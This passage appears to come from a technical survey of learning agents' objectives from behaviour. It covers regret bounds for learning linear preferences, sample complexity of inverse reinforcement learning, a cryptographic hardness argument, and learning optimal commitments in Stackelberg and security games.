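The square of the gap has dropped out, and what remains grows only in proportion to a. Cancelling at distance 4αs_t² keeps this loss to at most half of the estimate's progress. If the estimate reaches that distance in the middle of a step, it changes direction there and continues with the new H.

A budget like the earlier one, now tr(H⁻¹), covers the updates that they never cancel. This allows a larger step size, α = 1/(3√d), and gives a regret of at most 12.75√d. In one version of the method, a round takes about d² log T operations on average. It is still unknown whether a method can have both √d regret and a running time per round that doesn't depend on T. This proof also came from an AI system, Colosseum, which uses the Gemini 4 base model. Gupta and colleagues verified and edited it, and report that the proof checker Lean has confirmed all the results.

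A proper learner always has an estimate of w, but the estimate may be poor. Gupta and colleagues prove that theirs is always within about 1.46 of w. This is a weaker guarantee than the resident had before he saw any patients, because w has length at most 1 and so his first guess, zero, was already within 1 of it.

Random observations can also be less useful than chosen ones, even when regret is finite. If the menus come from a fixed distribution, the resident can stop after T patients, pick one of his past estimates at random, and use it from then on. Its expected shortfall on a new patient is at most R_T/T. With ten attributes, he needs about 4,000 patients to guarantee an expected shortfall of 0.01, and ten times as many for 0.001. The number of patients again grows as 1/ε, where ε is now the expected shortfall.

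Stronger assumptions about the menus or the weights give stronger guarantees. Kitaoka showed in September 2026 that the online Newton step makes only finitely many mistakes if all attributes are whole numbers within a fixed range, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the best action is always unique. Such menus allow only finitely many differences between two options, so every mistake adds at least some fixed positive amount to the loss. Since the total loss is finite, so is the number of mistakes. In November, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) extended the cancelling of updates to a much broader class of online learning problems. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, as economists often assume for a shopper, the regret is only of order log(d + 1). This doesn't contradict the lower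 bound of √d, because the proof of that bound needs weights that can be positive or negative.

### The bounds for ten attributes and a million patients

The bounds for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 are below. A dash means there is no explicit constant to compare.

| Method | Rate | Constants set to 1 | With the proved constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps (Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider) | √T | 1,000 | 2,000 |
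| Cones (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel) | d⁴ ln T | about 138,000 | — |
| Centroids (Gollapudi and colleagues) and Newton steps (Sakaue and colleagues) | d ln T | about 138 | — |
| Vote (*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*) | d | 10 | about 98 |
| Self-normalised updates (Cai and colleagues) | d | 10 | about 208 |
| Matrix weights (Sakaue) | √d | about 3.2 | about 6.6 million |
| Cancelled updates (Gupta and colleagues) | √d | about 3.2 | about 40 |

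The d⁴ ln T bound was an advance because it grows much more slowly with T than the older √T bound. But with ten attributes and the constants set to 1, it is larger than √T until T reaches about 60 billion, so a resident with a million patients would get a better guarantee from the older method.

Sakaue's matrix method has the best possible rate, but its bound is too large to guarantee anything for a million patients. The bound is 6.6 million, while the resident could lose at most 2 million even if every recommendation were as bad as possible. It falls below the bound of Cai and colleagues only when there are more than about ten billion attributes. The result still mattered because it showed that no lower bound above √d could exist and that a practical method with that rate was worth looking for. The bound of Gupta and colleagues has the same rate with a constant about 160,000 times smaller.

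Even the bound of Gupta and colleagues isn't the lowest for every T. If the resident expects fewer than about 400 patients, the 2√T bound for plain gradient steps is below 40. All these bounds are for the worst case, so they don't show which method would lose least on a real ward.

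## Rewards inferred from behaviour over many steps

The physician's choice for one patient had no effect on which patient came next, but many choices do affect what the agent can do later. A courier may accept a badly paid order because it ends in a district where the next orders are good, and an observer who looked only at that order would misjudge what she wants. The observer also needs to know where each order was likely to lead, even if the courier is fully rational and has finished learning the job.

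### A policy as a single choice

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. An agent moves among S states and has A actions in each. If it takes action a in state s at step h, it receives a reward r_h(s, a), here between −1 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a). These probabilities, called transitions, depend only on the current state, action and step. The process ends after H steps, and H is called the horizon.

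Suppose the courier works six hours an evening in five districts, and each hour accepts either a short order or a long one. Then S = 5, A = 2 and H = 6, and her rewards form a table of 60 numbers. Her policy specifies her choice in each district at each hour. That is 30 choices, so there are 2³⁰ possible policies, about a billion. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that her policy has the highest expected total reward, and looks for a reward table that would make this true.

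This is the earlier problem of a linear objective, with a huge menu. A policy's attributes are the probabilities that she takes each kind of order in each district at each hour. The expected total reward is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its matching reward, so the reward table is the weight vector w. Her policy gives one cut for each of the billion policies she passed over. But the attributes depend on the transitions, which the observer may not know. The menu also changes only if the city does, so once he knows her policy, watching her on further evenings adds no cuts.

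### All the rewards that fit

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Less trivial alternatives are also easy to construct. For example, we could charge the courier $5 whenever she enters the harbour or starts her shift there, and refund it when she leaves or goes home. Whatever she does, the charges and refunds cancel, so her best policy stays the same.

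The feasible reward set contains all the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. To construct any member of it, choose a number V_h(s) for every state and step, with V equal to zero after the last step, and a penalty c_h(s, a) ≥ 0 for every action the expert never takes. Then set

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′ | s, a)·V_{h+1}(s′) − c_h(s, a),

summing over the next states s′, with no penalty for the actions the expert does take. V_h(s) is what the expert can still expect to earn from state s onwards, and c_h(s, a) is what one wrong action would cost. The only other restriction is that rewards must stay between −1 and 1.

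The courier has 30 values and 30 penalties, and her reward table also has 60 entries. Knowing her entire policy therefore only rules out negative penalties, without reducing the number of unknowns.

Many methods use an extra criterion to pick one reward from the set that fits the expert's behaviour, such as the widest margin between the expert's policy and the alternatives. Two such methods can return different rewards from the same data, and any bound on their errors depends on the criterion. Much of the recent theoretical work instead estimates the whole set and leaves the choice of a single reward for later. The set depends only on the policy and the transitions.

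### Most of the samples go into the transitions

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples it takes to estimate the feasible set. Their observer can ask about any state, action and step, and each query returns one randomly drawn next state and the expert's own action. The estimate is accurate to ε if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε in every entry, and vice versa. In the worst case, any method that achieves this with probability 1 − δ needs at least on the order of

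(H³SA/ε²)·(log(1/δ) + S)

samples. If the transitions are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². A very simple strategy matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors. It queries every combination of state, action and step equally often, estimates the transitions from the observed frequencies, and stops when its confidence bounds guarantee precision ε.

The factor 1/ε² comes from estimating where actions lead, not from learning the expert's policy, which the observer already knows in the lower bound proved by Metelli and colleagues. In one of their hard cases, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε′. The agent then stays in that state for the remaining steps, so overlooking ε′ can shift the inferred rewards by about ε′H. The observer has to detect an ε′ of about ε/H, and telling a coin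 with that bias from a fair one takes about H²/ε² tosses. The unusual action could be any of A actions, in any of S states, at any of H steps, which brings the count to H³SA/ε². The extra S in the brackets comes from cases with many possible next states, where the observer has to estimate many probabilities at once.

Learning the policy takes far fewer samples than learning the transitions. If the courier always makes the same choice in the same situation, an observer can learn her policy from 30 queries. If he already knows the transitions, he can then write down the feasible set exactly. If he doesn't, the guarantee for the simple strategy requires about 190 million samples for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

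Learning from an expert who randomises among equally good actions takes more observations, but the number of extra observations doesn't depend on ε. This is because the feasible set depends on whether the expert ever takes an action, not on how often. If she takes each of her optimal actions in a state at least a tenth of the time, the chance of not seeing a particular one in 44 observations of that state is below 1%. Metelli and colleagues also show that if this minimum frequency can be arbitrarily small, no number of observations is enough.

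These results concern how precisely an observer can estimate the set of rewards consistent with the agent's behaviour. However precise the estimate, the set still includes the all-zero reward. Planning with a reward within ε of the true one would lose at most 2Hε in total reward, but the data don't show which rewards in the set are that close.

Narrowing the set of possible rewards by assumption can make the set unstable. Suppose we assume that the courier's reward depends only on where she is. Short orders take her to the harbour with probability 50.1% and otherwise to the station, while long orders are equally likely to take her to either. If she takes short orders, she must like the harbour at least as much as the station. But if the true probability is 49.9%, the same choice means she must like the station at least as much as the harbour. Metelli and colleagues show that, under this assumption,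 an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can move the estimated set by at least 1, half the range of rewards. They add that this problem comes from estimating the set through the transitions, and doesn't prove that such rewards are impossible to learn.

### Testing one reward at a time

In large environments, even learning the expert's policy takes many queries. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) considers linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions both depend linearly on d known features of the state and action. Even with this structure and a deterministic expert who can be queried at any state, estimating the feasible set takes a number of queries proportional to the number of states S, and is impossible if there are infinitely many states.

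They also argue that the feasible set is unhelpful because it excludes rewards that are almost right along with absurd ones. In their example, a diner values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and eats the muffin. The feasible set excludes a reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake, which is almost right, as well as one that gives both of them −1 and the soup 1, which is absurd.

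Lazzati and colleagues therefore ask how badly the expert would be doing if a candidate reward r were her true one:

C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r),

where J*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under r, and J^E(r) is what the expert's policy achieves. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with C(r) = 0. In the example, C is 0.01 for the swapped reward and 2 for the absurd one. But C is also 0.01 for a reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1, because a diner who always eats the muffin reveals nothing about how she ranks the other two.

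Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using any reward. For each candidate it then estimates J*(r) by planning with the exploration data, estimates J^E(r) from recordings of the expert, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. If the estimates of C are accurate to ε, it can misclassify only candidates within ε of the threshold. In linear problems, ignoring logarithmic factors other than log(1/δ), this takes about

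H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² recordings of the expert and H⁵d·(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration.

Neither count depends on the number of states. This time the number of expert recordings needed also grows as 1/ε², because J^E(r) is an average over evenings that vary by chance, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings.

In problems small enough to list every state, CATY-IRL needs on the order of (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) episodes of exploration if it must be ready to test any reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In linear problems, the number of episodes an observer needs to reject bad explanations doesn't grow with the number of states, but the all-zero reward still passes every test.

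### Other demonstrators and other data

Watching several agents can narrow the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines demonstrators who are all suboptimal and proves that the set shrinks as their number grows. But according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), when suboptimal experts are added to an optimal one, estimating the set takes more data than it would with the optimal expert alone.

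Observers who can't explore and have only old recordings can bound the feasible set but not learn it exactly. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes earlier work that learns one set inside the feasible set and another that contains it, and proves that no tighter pair is learnable.

An agent that randomises in a known way can reveal more about its reward than one that always picks the best action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model an agent that receives a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes the others. The reward is linear in d features, and the observer knows the transitions. The estimate is the weight vector that minimises J*(r) minus the average reward of the recorded trajectories. Up to a constant, this is the shortfall that CATY-IRL estimates, with the bonus now included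 in J*. The all-zero reward no longer fits every behaviour, because an agent with that reward would maximise only the bonus and act at random.

With n recorded trajectories, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, so an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error so that a mistake in the weights counts only to the extent that it affects behaviour. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when the environment is deterministic and the agent fits the model. The divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of trajectories also falls as 1/n, so reducing it to ε takes only about 1/ε trajectories. Earlier guarantees of this kind fell as 1/√n.

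### One policy answers a question in every state

An observer who can set the tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person with a fixed reward θ, which gives each state a value and reflects lasting concerns such as safety and courtesy. Each task adds a known reward R, such as one for parking a car, and may change the transitions. The person acts optimally for θ + R. Two versions of θ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same constant in every state, so the observer can set θ to zero in one reference state and try to find the rest. R is in known units, like the dispatcher's bonuses, so it fixes the scale of θ.

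Amin and colleagues design an environment where every state except the reference state has one action that stays and another that moves to the reference state, which has no exit. The starting state is random. In state s, the person stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so a single policy shows the sign of this sum in every state. The observer then adjusts R(s) separately for each state and asks for another policy, in effect running a binary search in every state at once.

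The number of demonstrations is therefore O(log(1/ε)) and does not depend on S. If each θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, ten policies determine every value to within 0.001, however many states there are. This is consistent with the counting argument for finite menus, because the person is choosing among 2^(S−1) policies and one answer can carry S − 1 bits. An observer who saw her choice in only one state at a time would need about ten choices per state.

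### Surprises when someone else sets the tasks

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that an adversary sets. For each task, a machine proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates her own policy; otherwise she shows the machine nothing. The shortfall is measured in average reward per step, with later steps counting less. The aim is to limit the total number of surprises over an endless series of tasks.

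The machine encloses the candidates for θ in an ellipsoid, as in the method of Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme, and proposes the policy that is best for its centre. Each surprise gives a cut through that centre. If θ has d unknown entries, each between −1 and 1, there are at most

2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε)

surprises, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,570, and each additional decimal digit of precision adds about 507. The number of possible policies doesn't matter. If the reward is linear in features of the states, d is the number of features, and the number of states doesn't matter either.

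Amin and colleagues also prove that the adversary can force at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) surprises by requiring a separate binary search for each entry of θ, as in the guessing problem of Lobel and colleagues. This leaves a gap of about a factor of d between the lower and upper bounds. Dewasurendra's voting method closes the gap for finite menus when there is no task reward, but it is too slow for most problems.

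As with the resident, a small number of surprises doesn't imply that the machine has identified θ. But an observer who can choose R may be able to identify θ, even in a fixed environment. Amin and colleagues show that some sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) task rewards identifies θ, provided the available policies visit the states in sufficiently varied proportions. If every action has the same effect, no task reward helps identify θ.

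These logarithmic counts assume that a demonstration shows how often the person's policy visits every state. If she demonstrates a single trajectory, what the machine observes depends partly on chance. Amin and colleagues have her start from the state where the machine went wrong, because a trajectory from the usual start might never reach it. The machine then averages a batch of these trajectories before making each cut. With ten states, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, a batch contains about 3,500 trajectories. The bound on surprises also grows to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

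### When the data contain the answer but no one can compute it

The number of samples does not determine the time needed to use them. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *IRL is hard* describes a game in which a single episode determines the unknown part of the objective, but no efficient algorithm can find it. A Teacher plays the game while a Student watches. The Teacher's objective depends on one bit, α, which the Student has to learn and the Gamemaster who runs the environment already knows.

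The game uses public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. It also uses the parity of a message x under a string t of the same length. To find it, count the positions where both x and t have a 1. The parity is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Each episode runs as follows:

1. The Gamemaster creates two pairs of keys and publishes the public ones.
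2. The Teacher picks two random messages of n bits, encrypts one with each key, and publishes the encrypted versions.
3. The Gamemaster decrypts both messages and secretly tosses a coin. He then publishes a random string for each message. If the coin shows heads, he chooses the strings so that the two messages have different parities. If it shows tails, he chooses them so that both messages have parity 1 − α.
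4. The Teacher publishes one of her two original messages. She earns 2 if its parity is α and 1 otherwise.

After heads, she publishes the message with parity α. After tails, neither message has that parity, so she picks one at random. There are four possible cases:

| α | Coin | Parity of the published message | Parity of the hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Tails | 1 | 1 |
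| 1 | Heads | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Tails | 0 | 0 |

The published message is equally likely to have parity 0 or 1 whatever α is, so the Student learns nothing about α from it. The hidden message always has parity 1 − α. The Student has the public key and the encrypted version of the hidden message, which together determine the hidden message. With unlimited time, he could encrypt each of the 2ⁿ possible messages until one matched, and he would know α after one episode. But if the encryption is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can guess the hidden parity noticeably better than chance. More episodes don't help, because they only give him more messages that he can't decrypt.

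The full construction includes an Adversary who tries to guess the Teacher's random choices and reduces her reward when he succeeds. This forces her to choose truly at random, so she can't use those choices as a code to tell the Student what α is. Kosoy notes that the Adversary isn't needed if the Student only watches and the Teacher isn't trying to signal.

Exact centroids were also hard to compute, but an approximation worked almost as well. Here the Student has only one bit to learn, and no efficient Student can guess it noticeably better than a coin toss. The bounds for problems with a limited number of states don't help either, because messages of n bits require at least 2ⁿ states.

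The result assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. A weaker assumption, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, is enough if the environment may use a lot of computation. The argument also requires that the Student not play the game himself. If he did, he would know both messages, and any episode with equal parities would reveal α. Kosoy proposes that the Gamemaster make the parities differ whenever the Student plays, but this works only if the environment can tell who is playing. If it can't, a Student who secretly and randomly takes turns with the Teacher might learn α by comparing results. Kosoy expects that an efficient method of this kind exists, but leaves the proof to later work.

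Readers of the essay objected that an environment built to hide the answer is a poor model of ordinary human preferences. One suggested that the Teacher could give up one episode's reward to announce α. Kosoy replied that people can't fully state what they want, and that in a typical complex environment an efficient observer would probably recover only part of the objective. The construction proves only that no efficient method works in every environment, so it doesn't show how much an observer could recover in a typical one. Kosoy asked the critics to define a class of environments that excludes such cases but can still contain other agents as complex as the learner. Nobody in the discussion offered one.

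## Learning a follower's payoffs by committing to strategies

A tram company has two lines, A and B, and one ticket inspector. Every evening it announces the probability p that he will work on line A the next morning. A commuter who can take either line reads the announcement and decides what to do. A ride on A is worth $10 to him, a ride on B is worth $8, and a day ticket costs $5.20. If the inspector catches him without a ticket, he has to get off and walk, and the ride is worth nothing. His payoffs in dollars are:

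| | Inspector on A | Inspector on B |
|---|---|---|
| Rides A without a ticket | 0 | 10 |
| Rides B without a ticket | 8 | 0 |
| Buys a ticket and rides A | 4.80 | 4.80 |

This is a Stackelberg game. The leader, here the company, commits to a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each of its actions. The follower sees these probabilities, but not which action will be drawn, and plays a best response. By convention, a follower with several best responses chooses the one that is best for the leader. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed that a firm can gain by committing to its output before a rival does.

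The company gains too. It earns the ticket price if the commuter buys one, and it saves $2 whenever the inspector works on A, which is nearer his depot. Without an announcement, it would send the inspector to A every day. The commuter would expect this and ride B for free, so the company would get only the $2. If it announces p = 0.6, the commuter buys a ticket, and the company gets 5.20 + 0.6 × 2 = $6.40 on average. But to find 0.6, the company has to know something about the commuter's payoffs.

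In 2009, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, asked how a leader could learn this from the follower's responses. The practical case they had in mind was Los Angeles airport, which already used a system based on Stackelberg games to choose the locations of road checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols. That system's method took the follower's payoffs as given.

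Each announcement is a question the company chooses, just as the dispatcher chose which bonuses to offer. The dispatcher could use payments for particular answers to keep three districts out of the comparison, but the company can only change p. It can't add payments or remove options.

### Regions with flat borders

Riding A for free is worth 10(1 − p) to the commuter, riding B for free is worth 8p, and buying a ticket is worth 4.80 regardless of p. So he rides A for free when p is below 0.52, buys a ticket when p is between 0.52 and 0.60, and rides B for free when p is above 0.60. These three intervals are his best-response regions. The two free rides are equally good at p = 5/9, but he buys a ticket there, so the company never sees him choose between them.

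If the company had three lines, its possible announcements would form a triangle with a corner for each line. With m leader actions, they form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in m − 1 dimensions. The follower's expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so a flat border separates the commitments where he prefers one action from those where he prefers another. The regions are therefore convex, meaning that if he responds to two commitments with the same action, he also responds with it to every mixture of them.

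Within a region, the follower's response is fixed and the leader's payoff is linear, so the leader does best at one of the region's corners. For the company, the best corner is p = 0.60. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that some best commitment always lies at a corner of a region with positive volume, so the leader can ignore any region that is just a point or a line. Once the leader knows the regions, it can find the best corner by solving one linear program for each follower action.

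The company can use binary search to find the borders. At p = 0 the commuter rides A for free, and at p = 1 he rides B for free. The company then tries 0.5 (A), 0.75 (B), 0.625 (B) and 0.5625, where he buys a ticket. One border lies on each side of 0.5625, and locating them to within 0.001 takes five more announcements for each. The whole search takes 16 days.

If the company knows that a border is a fraction with a small denominator, it can round to the exact value once the interval is short enough. In general, if the follower's payoffs have L bits, a search between suitable starting points takes a number of steps proportional to L.

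### The cost of finding a small region

Suppose the ticket costs $5.55 instead, so buying it is worth only $4.45 to the commuter. He now buys only when p is between 0.555 and 0.55625, which is 1/800 of the possible range. A company that announced random probabilities would need 800 days on average to see him buy a ticket. Binary search finds this region on the tenth halving, because the region lies between the other two and the search closes in on the point where his answer changes. With three or more leader actions, a small region can lie outside every line the leader searches.

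The algorithm of Letchford and colleagues begins with random commitments. Let n be the number of follower actions, and let v be the smallest relevant region's share of all commitments. The leader needs on the order of (n log n)/v tries to hit every region with high probability.

It then looks for the borders. Searching straight from one known region to another might fail to find the border between them, because a third region can get in the way. The leader therefore keeps an overestimate of each region and proceeds as follows:

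1. It commits to a point where two of the overestimates overlap. The follower's response shows that at least one of the two is too large there.
2. It runs a binary search from this point towards a known point of a region that it has overestimated, and so finds one point on a new border.
3. It draws a tiny simplex at random around that point. Some of the simplex's corners lie on each side of the border, and binary searches between m pairs of them give enough points to determine the whole border.

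Each border takes about mL commitments, and there are at most n(n − 1)/2 borders, so the total is

O((n log n)/v + mn²L).

This assumes that no two borders coincide and that the leader can ignore regions smaller than v. The follower must also be myopic, like the courier.

The second term is modest, but 1/v can be as large as 2^(mL), which is about a billion with three leader actions and ten-bit payoffs. Searching for borders takes only logarithmically many commitments, but the random tries can take as many as checking every possibility.

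### Checking corners instead

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, replaced the random tries with a search of corners. For each known follower action, the leader uses the borders found so far to draw an overestimate of the action's region, then commits to the strategy at each corner of that overestimate. If the follower plays the action at every corner, he also plays it everywhere in between because the region is convex, so the overestimate is exact. If he plays something else at any corner, the leader has found a new action or learned that there is another border to find.

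This takes

O(mn²L + n·C(m + n, m))

commitments, where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from m + n. It limits the number of corners of one region. With three leader actions and ten follower actions, it is 286, or 2,860 for all ten regions. The number of corners doesn't depend on L or on how small the regions are. The count is polynomial if either player has a fixed number of actions, but exponential if both numbers grow together.

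Peng and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable using an example in which the leader has m actions and the follower has m + 2. Each of the follower's first m actions is attractive only if the leader plays the matching action with probability above 2/m. When no probability is that high, the follower plays a default action. The corners of the default region are the commitments that divide the probability equally among half of the leader's actions. The follower's last action is either never best or best only very close to one of these corners.

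Everywhere else, the follower behaves as if the last action didn't exist. Even a leader who knows all the follower's other payoffs may still have to try the corners one at a time. With 30 leader actions, there are about 155 million corners. Because the last action is worth far more to the leader than the others, the leader has to find out whether the follower would ever play it to make even a roughly optimal commitment.

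This doesn't follow from the counting argument that gave the dispatcher a minimum of 17 evenings, because that argument assumes the observer can find questions whose possible answers are all about equally likely. Here the leader could have predicted the answer to nearly every question, just as most entries in the logbook of random bonuses were predictable.

Payments to the follower would solve the problem because they can reveal how far an action is from being best, whereas a commitment reveals only which action is best. The leader would play each of its 30 actions with certainty and, for each one, search for the payment at which the follower switches to each of his other 31 actions. At a precision of 30 binary digits, this takes about 28,000 rounds.

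### Security games

The structure of some games rules out such hiding places. In a security game, a defender assigns guards to n targets, and an attacker who knows each target's probability of being guarded chooses which target to attack. Both players' payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is guarded. A commitment is therefore a list of n probabilities, even if there are a huge number of ways to assign the guards.

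*Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gave the first efficient learning algorithm for these games. For each target, the commitments that make the attacker choose it form a convex region. The defender doesn't know the region's shape, but can test whether a commitment is inside it by playing that commitment and seeing which target the attacker chooses. The algorithm uses a general method for finding the best point of a convex region from such tests and one starting point inside the region. According to Peng and colleagues, the algorithm needs about n^6.5·L commitments, ignoring logarithmic factors.

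Peng and colleagues reduced this to about n³L by replacing the search of corners with a single question. To check the overestimate for target i, the defender guards i as heavily as the overestimate allows and leaves unguarded every target the attacker has not yet chosen. If the attacker chooses i, he would not prefer any of those other targets anywhere in the overestimate. If he chooses one of them, the defender has discovered a new region. This takes at most 2n questions, and the rest of the count comes from locating borders. With ten targets, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 3,200 if the constants are similar.

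The method requires that guards who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of them. It reduces the number of commitments needed, but not the computing time. Finding the best commitment in such games can be NP-hard even when each guard covers at most two targets and the defender knows every payoff.

Querying the attacker may lead to losses, because the defender has to leave real targets unguarded to see what the attacker does. Letchford and colleagues acknowledged that the losses during learning might be too great for security work and suggested online commerce as a better fit.

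### Removing the assumptions

For general games, the bound of Peng and colleagues needs four conditions:

- Every region is either empty or has a volume of at least 2^(−nL).
- When the follower is indifferent, he picks whichever action the algorithm needs.
- No m + 1 borders, including the edges of the simplex, meet at one point.
- No two borders between regions coincide.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues removed all four. They map one region completely before looking for another, and draw the next starting point from the unmapped part of the simplex. They will find any remaining region, however small, once they have mapped everything around it.

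At a corner, the follower may be indifferent between several actions. To avoid relying on these ties, the leader commits to a point a tiny distance from the corner, towards a point known to be inside the region. Because the payoffs have only L bits, a border can't pass arbitrarily close to a corner without touching it. If the distance is small enough, the action being tested is therefore best at the new point exactly when it is best at the corner.

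They also found that the older algorithm can take exponentially many samples even when all four conditions hold. Suppose a binary search runs along a line that crosses two borders, and it can detect the border it needs only from a very short stretch at one end. If the stretch is a fraction r of the line, the search takes about log(1/r) steps to reach it. This is usually harmless, but if the leader draws the endpoint at random from all real-valued commitments, 1/r can be exponential in 2^L. The search then takes about 2^L steps, or about a million for 20-bit payoffs.

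Their solution is to draw the random points from a finite grid. A coarse grid keeps the searches short but makes it more likely that a point falls exactly where borders meet, in which case the algorithm may fail. A finer grid reduces this risk and lengthens the searches. For a failure probability of at most ζ, the algorithm needs

Õ(n²·(m⁷L·log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m)))

commitments. The table compares the three bounds for three leader actions, ten follower actions and ten-bit payoffs, with constants set to 1 and, in the last row, the logarithmic factors left out.

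| Algorithm | Smallest region | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Letchford and colleagues | 1% of the simplex | about 5,300 |
| Letchford and colleagues | 2^(−30) of the simplex | about 25 billion |
| Peng and colleagues | at least 2^(−100) in volume | about 5,900 |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | any size | about 2.2 million |

If every region takes up at least 1% of the simplex, random tries take no more queries than checking corners. The most general algorithm has a much higher bound than the one it corrects, mainly because of the factor m⁷, but its bound still depends logarithmically on precision and requires none of the four conditions.

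### Followers of several unknown types

All of this assumes that the follower's payoffs never change. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower's type is drawn at random each round, and each type has its own payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* considers a leader who knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common they are. Regret here means the leader's loss compared with always playing the best commitment. The regret of order 2^(2L) mentioned earlier, for a leader who sees only the follower's actions, occurs in a game with just three leader actions, four follower actions and three equally common types.

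The proof divides the triangle of the leader's possible commitments into a grid of 1/s² small triangles with sides of length s, one of which is the target. If the leader commits to a point in the target, every follower type plays an action that is worth 1 to the leader; otherwise, each type plays one of three other actions, all worth 0 to the leader.

If there were only one type of follower, the leader could find the target quickly. Each of the three worthless actions corresponds to one side of the target, and the follower plays the one for the side that the leader has missed by the most, which shows the leader which way to move. But the three types match the actions to the sides differently, so at any commitment outside the target, each type plays a different action. The leader therefore sees each worthless action with probability one third at every such commitment, and learns only that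 it has missed.

The leader does best by trying points where small triangles meet. At most six meet at any point, so each round rules out at most six. If the target is equally likely to be any small triangle, then after 1/(24s²) rounds the leader has at least a three in four chance of never having hit it and therefore having earned nothing.

The theorem counts the bits of a payoff's numerator and denominator together, so the exponent 2L is right only up to a constant factor. But the payoffs in the construction can all be multiples of s/2. If each has L binary digits after the point, so that ε = 2^(−L), the small triangles can have sides of 2ε, and there are 1/(4ε²) of them. The number of rounds therefore grows as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). With 20 digits, there are about 275 billion small triangles, and the chance of having earned nothing after 11 billion rounds is still three in four.

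The result depends on the leader knowing neither the payoffs nor the types it has faced. If the leader sees each follower's type after the round, it can learn the regions of each type separately. Letchford and colleagues had already suggested this, but their count grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of the rarest type, because the leader has to wait for that type to appear. The 2026 algorithm ignores types too rare to matter at its current precision. It works in stages:

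1. It estimates how common the types are to within some error e, which takes about 1/e² rounds.
2. It learns the regions of every type it has found to be common enough.
3. It discards all commitments that are clearly worse than the best one, then halves e.

Each round of a stage adds at most about Ke to the regret, where K is the number of types, so a stage of 1/e² rounds adds about K/e. The last stage adds the most, and total regret grows as √T when the number of leader actions is fixed. The precision of the payoffs affects only a term that grows with a power of log T.

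Knowing the payoffs also makes the problem manageable, even if the leader never observes a follower's type. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who faces N followers at once. The leader knows each follower type's payoffs but not how often the types occur. The followers' payoffs don't depend on one another's actions.

With 20 followers, three types and four actions, there are 4^60 ways to assign an action to every type of every follower, but far fewer can occur as best responses when the leader has two actions. Each type of each follower then has at most six switching points, one for each pair of the follower's actions. There are at most 360 such points in total, so they divide the leader's strategies into at most 361 regions, each with a single response pattern. In general, with N followers, K types, n actions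 per follower and m leader actions, the number of regions is at most of order N^m·K^m·n^(2m), which is polynomial in N when m is fixed.

Within a region, all the responses are fixed and the leader's expected payoff is linear. One of the algorithms of Personnat and colleagues treats the regions as options to try, and favours those that might still be best. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows as √T when the leader sees only actions, and regret is of order √(mT) or better when the leader also sees types. Adding followers therefore makes little difference when types are visible. Personnat and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order √T, even with known payoffs and visible types, because the leader still has to estimate how common the types are.

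### What the leader needs to know

The tram company doesn't need the commuter's full payoff table. It earns at most $2 when he rides for free, so only the region where he buys a ticket matters. Within that region it earns more as p rises, so it needs to find only the upper border. It can skip the five announcements used to locate the lower border and finish in 11 days.

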